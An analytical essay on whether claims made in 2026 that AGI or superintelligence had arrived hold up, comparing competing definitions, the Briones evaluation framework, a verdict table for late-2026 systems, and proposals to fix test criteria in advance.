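Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on well-known tests doesn't establish. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the cases.

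Their history is only partly right, because there was never a single original standard that later writers could have watered down. Goertzel and Pennachin did want AGI to have some control over itself, whereas Chen and colleagues say that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence. But Gubrud, who used the term first, was interested in whether a machine could replace a person in a factory or an army.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' second argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a famous experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent one, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident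 answers.

The news experiment supports better testing more than it supports examining a system's internal processes. Overconfidence is a behaviour that a test of metacognition would detect. The argument about processes is also hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as the original standard. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent collects, whatever happens inside it.

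Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain what it does, without inferring any intelligence. Establishing AGI would therefore require evidence that the mechanism alone can't account for the behaviour. No machine could meet this requirement if engineers fully understood how it worked, and neither could people if neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain. Bergen also disputes that anyone has such an explanation for language models, because researchers know how they trained the models but not, in detail, how the abilities emerged.

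In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. Anyone who rejects functionalism may deny that language models think. But most definitions of AGI deliberately avoid the question of whether a system thinks, so rejecting functionalism doesn't show that a model lacks the abilities they require.

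Some of the critics' factual claims are also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote before any system did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the kind of unfamiliar task they had in mind. Their point that people still formulate most of the tasks has held up better.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, suggesting a range of five to 20 years. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

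Huang then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the interview, Huang imagined an AI agent creating a little app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business. Two billion customers would bring in $1 billion. Huang said that websites no more sophisticated than that made fortunes in the early years of the internet.

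This is only a possibility so far, and the definition is poor even if it happens. The success of a novelty app depends heavily on luck. If an AI launched a million apps and one made its owner rich, the 999,999 failures would be better evidence of its business sense. One successful app also would not show that the system could teach a class or run a laboratory. Later in the interview, Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 of the agents building a company like Nvidia at "zero percent".

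### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many features of later ones. But Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," which is a claim about the present.

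Three days after the release, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Nvidia sells the chips. He clearly does, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't refute it.

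AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed. Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 score, the results it lists come mostly from OpenAI and range from 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had not been tested directly on several of the proposed abilities.

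The comparison also shows how easily people can credit one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it. A company with separate models that prove theorems, make videos and drive cars has a general system only if someone combines them into one that can choose the right model for each task.

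Forrester offered the clearest definition of the group. It expects AGI in four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent) and says that Astra has reached the first. Forrester describes a competent AGI as one that can carry out related tasks over several days, identify gaps in its own knowledge and refine its work using memory and self-critique. But such a system only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would call narrow AI.

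The best reply to these claims came from Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Halperin concluded that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". One task with an older model is weak evidence about Astra, but an educated adult could finish this kind of task alone.

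### Superintelligence in November

By November the claims went beyond AGI. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The original proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by the 27th, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

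Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he didn't name the model he meant or give specific evidence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases, though it had not been at the start of the year. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg reports that he offered no evidence either. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but acknowledges that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

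LeCun replied to Musk that there was still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive itself in all conditions. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes some of the responses. One person objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, but at 16 waking hours a day, 17 years is only about 100,000 hours, and even two billion hours of data would be 20,000 times as much. Another person said that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and that it doesn't matter whether anyone calls them level 5. That is a better reply, because a car can be more useful than most drivers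 without being able to handle every road.

LeCun's examples are strong evidence against the claim that a system is superhuman at everything. They are no evidence against the claim that it is an AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because that definition leaves out bodily skills. The Riemann proof would show superhuman performance in mathematics, but that alone would not establish AGI, since Morris and colleagues' scale has a separate category for systems that are superhuman in one area, such as AlphaFold.

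### Separating the facts from the word

One way to find out what people disagree about is to restate their claims without the term "AGI". The following three claims might all come up in an argument about Astra:

- It can win unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.
- It can learn a job over several weeks without keeping notes.
- A system that can't learn a job over several weeks isn't generally intelligent.

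Both sides accept the first claim, at least for ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. The second is an unanswered factual question that an experiment could settle. The third is about what "generally intelligent" means, which no experiment on Astra could settle.

Halperin's playlists show how the two kinds of disagreement get mixed up. An enthusiast can say that the model did the job, and a sceptic can say that it needed three hours of supervision. Both are right about what happened, but they disagree about whether doing a job includes doing it unsupervised.

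In 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, critics largely agreed with the researchers about what GPT-4 could do, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

The word "AGI" can still obscure disagreements about facts. When Huang says that AGI has arrived, many listeners will expect AI to be able to do most office jobs, including jobs it has never been tested on. That expectation could be wrong even if every published score is correct.

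### A framework for judging the claims

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposed a procedure for comparing definitions by how well each would work as a public standard, so that independent judges could decide whether a system had met it. The procedure doesn't determine which definition is true.

The procedure rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

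1. Is there a test whose result others could reproduce?
2. Does the definition require breadth across areas that someone fixed in advance, or success at tasks the system was not prepared for?
3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Is the standard of comparison precise, such as which people the system has to match?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who would gain from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The audit isn't scored, because having an interest in the outcome doesn't make a definition wrong.

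Briones groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and rates one example from each group.

| What counts | Example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
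| Position on a scale | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A full set of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiently | Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is that no shared definition is possible or desirable. It gets a low rating for its test and no rating on the other criteria.

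Briones then applies the definitions to a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first kind of definition could support the claim. The charter's definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the other three did not support the claim.

The claim sounds strong because it combines an easy test with a demanding comparison. "A well-educated adult" suggests someone who can read, reason, remember and learn, but "many tasks" lets the claimant leave out the ones the system fails. The paper's main warning is that when the person making a claim also chooses the benchmark, a favourable verdict may reflect the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues' second tier is open to the same objection, because they described it after models had achieved gold-medal scores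 at olympiads. Critics can also be selective, since they can always choose a task that the latest system fails.

The framework is useful as a checklist, but its ratings need independent confirmation. Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned all the ratings, and says that nobody has yet tested whether other judges would agree. Some ratings look generous. Hendrycks and colleagues get a high rating for their comparison with a well-educated adult, although they did not give their exam to any adults. They also get a high rating for reproducibility, although they accept that two graders may reach different totals. Some of the evidence is also out of date, including ARC-AGI-2 results from before the best systems came close to saturating that benchmark.

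### Verdicts on the systems of late 2026

The table applies the main definitions and tests to the strongest systems of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. "Not measured" means nobody appears to have published a result that would settle the question. The table omits Legg and Hutter's formula because it sets no threshold.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
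|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad ability at expert level | Met | They judged that models had reached this level by February, and later models are stronger |
| Forrester: competent AGI | Met | Forrester judges that Astra has reached this stage, which allows close supervision and a single domain |
| Morris and colleagues: at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not measured | Their last rating, in September 2025, was lower but predates these systems |
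| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Not measured | GPT-5 scored 57%, and no newer model has a full profile |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median adult on all ten faculties | Not measured | Nobody has published the human scores |
| Hassabis: everything the human mind can do | Not met | He includes the bodily control of elite athletes, and robots are far behind even children |
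| Chollet: no task is easy for people but hard for AI | Not met | Many physical tasks still are; whether any purely mental ones remain is unclear |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not measured | Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects in July, but the newest systems have no published result |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: $100 billion in profits | Not met | OpenAI was losing money and did not expect to break even until 2030 |
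| Fridman: building a $1 billion company | Not met | An analyst still called it hypothetical in September, and no example has emerged |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten difficult tasks | Not measured | No published trial appears to cover all ten |
| Ng: a surprise job lasting several days | Not measured | Nobody appears to have run the test |

Current systems meet two of the definitions, and both allow serious weaknesses. Half of the verdicts are "not measured", so for many definitions neither those who say AGI is here nor those who deny it have the evidence they need.

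### When someone has to decide

A contract can require a decision about whether AGI has been achieved, even when researchers would prefer to postpone it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft became the preferred company for commercialising OpenAI's technology, but only until AGI was achieved. OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when that had happened, even though OpenAI had an interest in ending the arrangement. Kahn reports that a 2023 contract between the companies added the $100 billion profit threshold.

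The companies changed this in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would continue until it did. A panel removes one conflict of interest, but its members would still need a definition. They would presumably conclude that Astra is AGI if they used Chen's definition, but not if they used Hassabis's.

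In April 2026 a further amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Much less money therefore depends on whether AGI has been reached. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the published terms don't explain the change or say whether the panel still has a role.

Forecasters also need a rule for deciding who was right, and its wording can matter a great deal. In one survey, experts gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they gave the same odds for the full automation of labour only by 2116. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

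Legg, who suggested the name AGI, recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Since he still treats its arrival as uncertain, he evidently doesn't think it has happened yet. His standard, as Kahn reports it, is an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

Halperin would rather watch real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save now, and businesses want to borrow more, so rates should rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, real rates should rise by about eight points. Roytburg reports that they have climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres,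 and that Astra's release added little. Around earlier major releases, long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average.

Investors risk their own money, so their opinion is harder to fake than a claim in a press release. But interest rates reflect expected growth, which also depends on the cost of running AI, regulation and how fast companies adopt it. For example, rates might barely change if an AGI cost $500 an hour to run.

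### Why the moment may be clear only afterwards

Abilities reach the human level at different times. Suppose successive systems pass the median adult in reasoning in 2025, in vision in 2026 and in long-term memory in 2029. AGI would arrive in 2026 under a rule that requires most of these abilities and in 2029 under a rule that requires all of them, though nothing special would happen to the technology in either year.

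Testing also takes time. Finding out whether a system can remember a month of work takes at least a month, and collecting human scores for comparison takes longer. By then the developer may have released a newer model.

A system may also have an ability that testers haven't yet found a way to reveal. IEEE Spectrum warns that tests can overestimate ability as well as underestimate it. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's body language, while other test-takers seem less capable than they are because the procedure is unfamiliar. For instance, OpenAI got a much higher ARC-AGI-3 score from GPT-5.6 Sol by letting it keep its earlier reasoning, without changing the model. If something similar happened with a broader test, people might discover that a system released a year earlier had met their definition all along.

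Hindsight would settle many factual questions, but not which development should count as the arrival of AGI. If AI transforms the economy in the 2030s, people may look back on Astra as the first AGI, but they may equally choose GPT-4 or a model from 2028.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Researchers can stop people from choosing a definition of AGI after seeing the results, although they can't pinpoint when an ill-defined threshold is crossed. The choice of definition can greatly change a system's score. GPT-5 averages 57% across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, but it would score 84% if only its five best abilities counted and 30% if only its five worst did.

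Every further choice gives a claimant more tests to pick from. With four sets of tasks, three groups of people and three aggregation rules, there are 36 possible tests. If a system had a 5% chance of passing each one and the results were independent, it would have an 84% chance of passing at least one. Real results would be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a claimant who tried many of the tests could still have much more than a 5% chance of finding one the system passes.

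To prevent this, testers would have to publish five things before they ran the test:

- The tasks, or a procedure for drawing them from a private collection. This stops an enthusiast from leaving out memory, and a sceptic from adding a new requirement later.
- The human sample, since a system's rank depends on who is in it.
- The aggregation rule, including the lowest acceptable score on any one ability.
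- The judges, who should have no financial interest in the verdict, and a way to appeal.
- The exact system and its harness, so that nobody can credit it with what another model did.

According to AGI Society, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten varied tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Fixing the tasks and the pass mark made it harder for either side to change its standard after Astra came out. But judges would still have to agree on what counts as an Oscar-worthy screenplay. The list is also far too hard to be a minimum standard, since very few educated adults could write such a screenplay.

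A fixed test becomes less useful as developers learn its format and researchers discover that it measures the wrong thing. In response, testers can regularly replace the questions while keeping the procedure for selecting them, and apply any rule changes only to systems they haven't tested yet. A system that passed under the old rules would keep its result, labelled with the version of the test.

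Hassabis and Chen could each register a test in advance, stating what result would change his mind. This would not make them agree on the definition, and the same system might pass one test and fail the other.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

Some researchers think the search for a threshold is a mistake. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers general intelligence a meaningless concept when applied to AI. He makes an exception for g, which he compares to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, an expert named Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

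The uneven abilities of AI systems support this view. A single threshold is most useful when abilities rise together, as height and weight do in a growing child. If a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis but needed help moving a playlist, placing it above or below a threshold would discard most of what is known about it.

A word with a vague boundary can still be meaningful. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that matched the best people at everything clearly would be. The systems of late 2026 are somewhere in between, where the term "AGI" is least informative.

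People who make decisions about these systems can use a different threshold for each purpose. A hospital that wants AI to check prescriptions needs to know how often the system and the hospital's pharmacists each miss a dangerous dose. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know whether the system will remember in March what a pupil found difficult in January.
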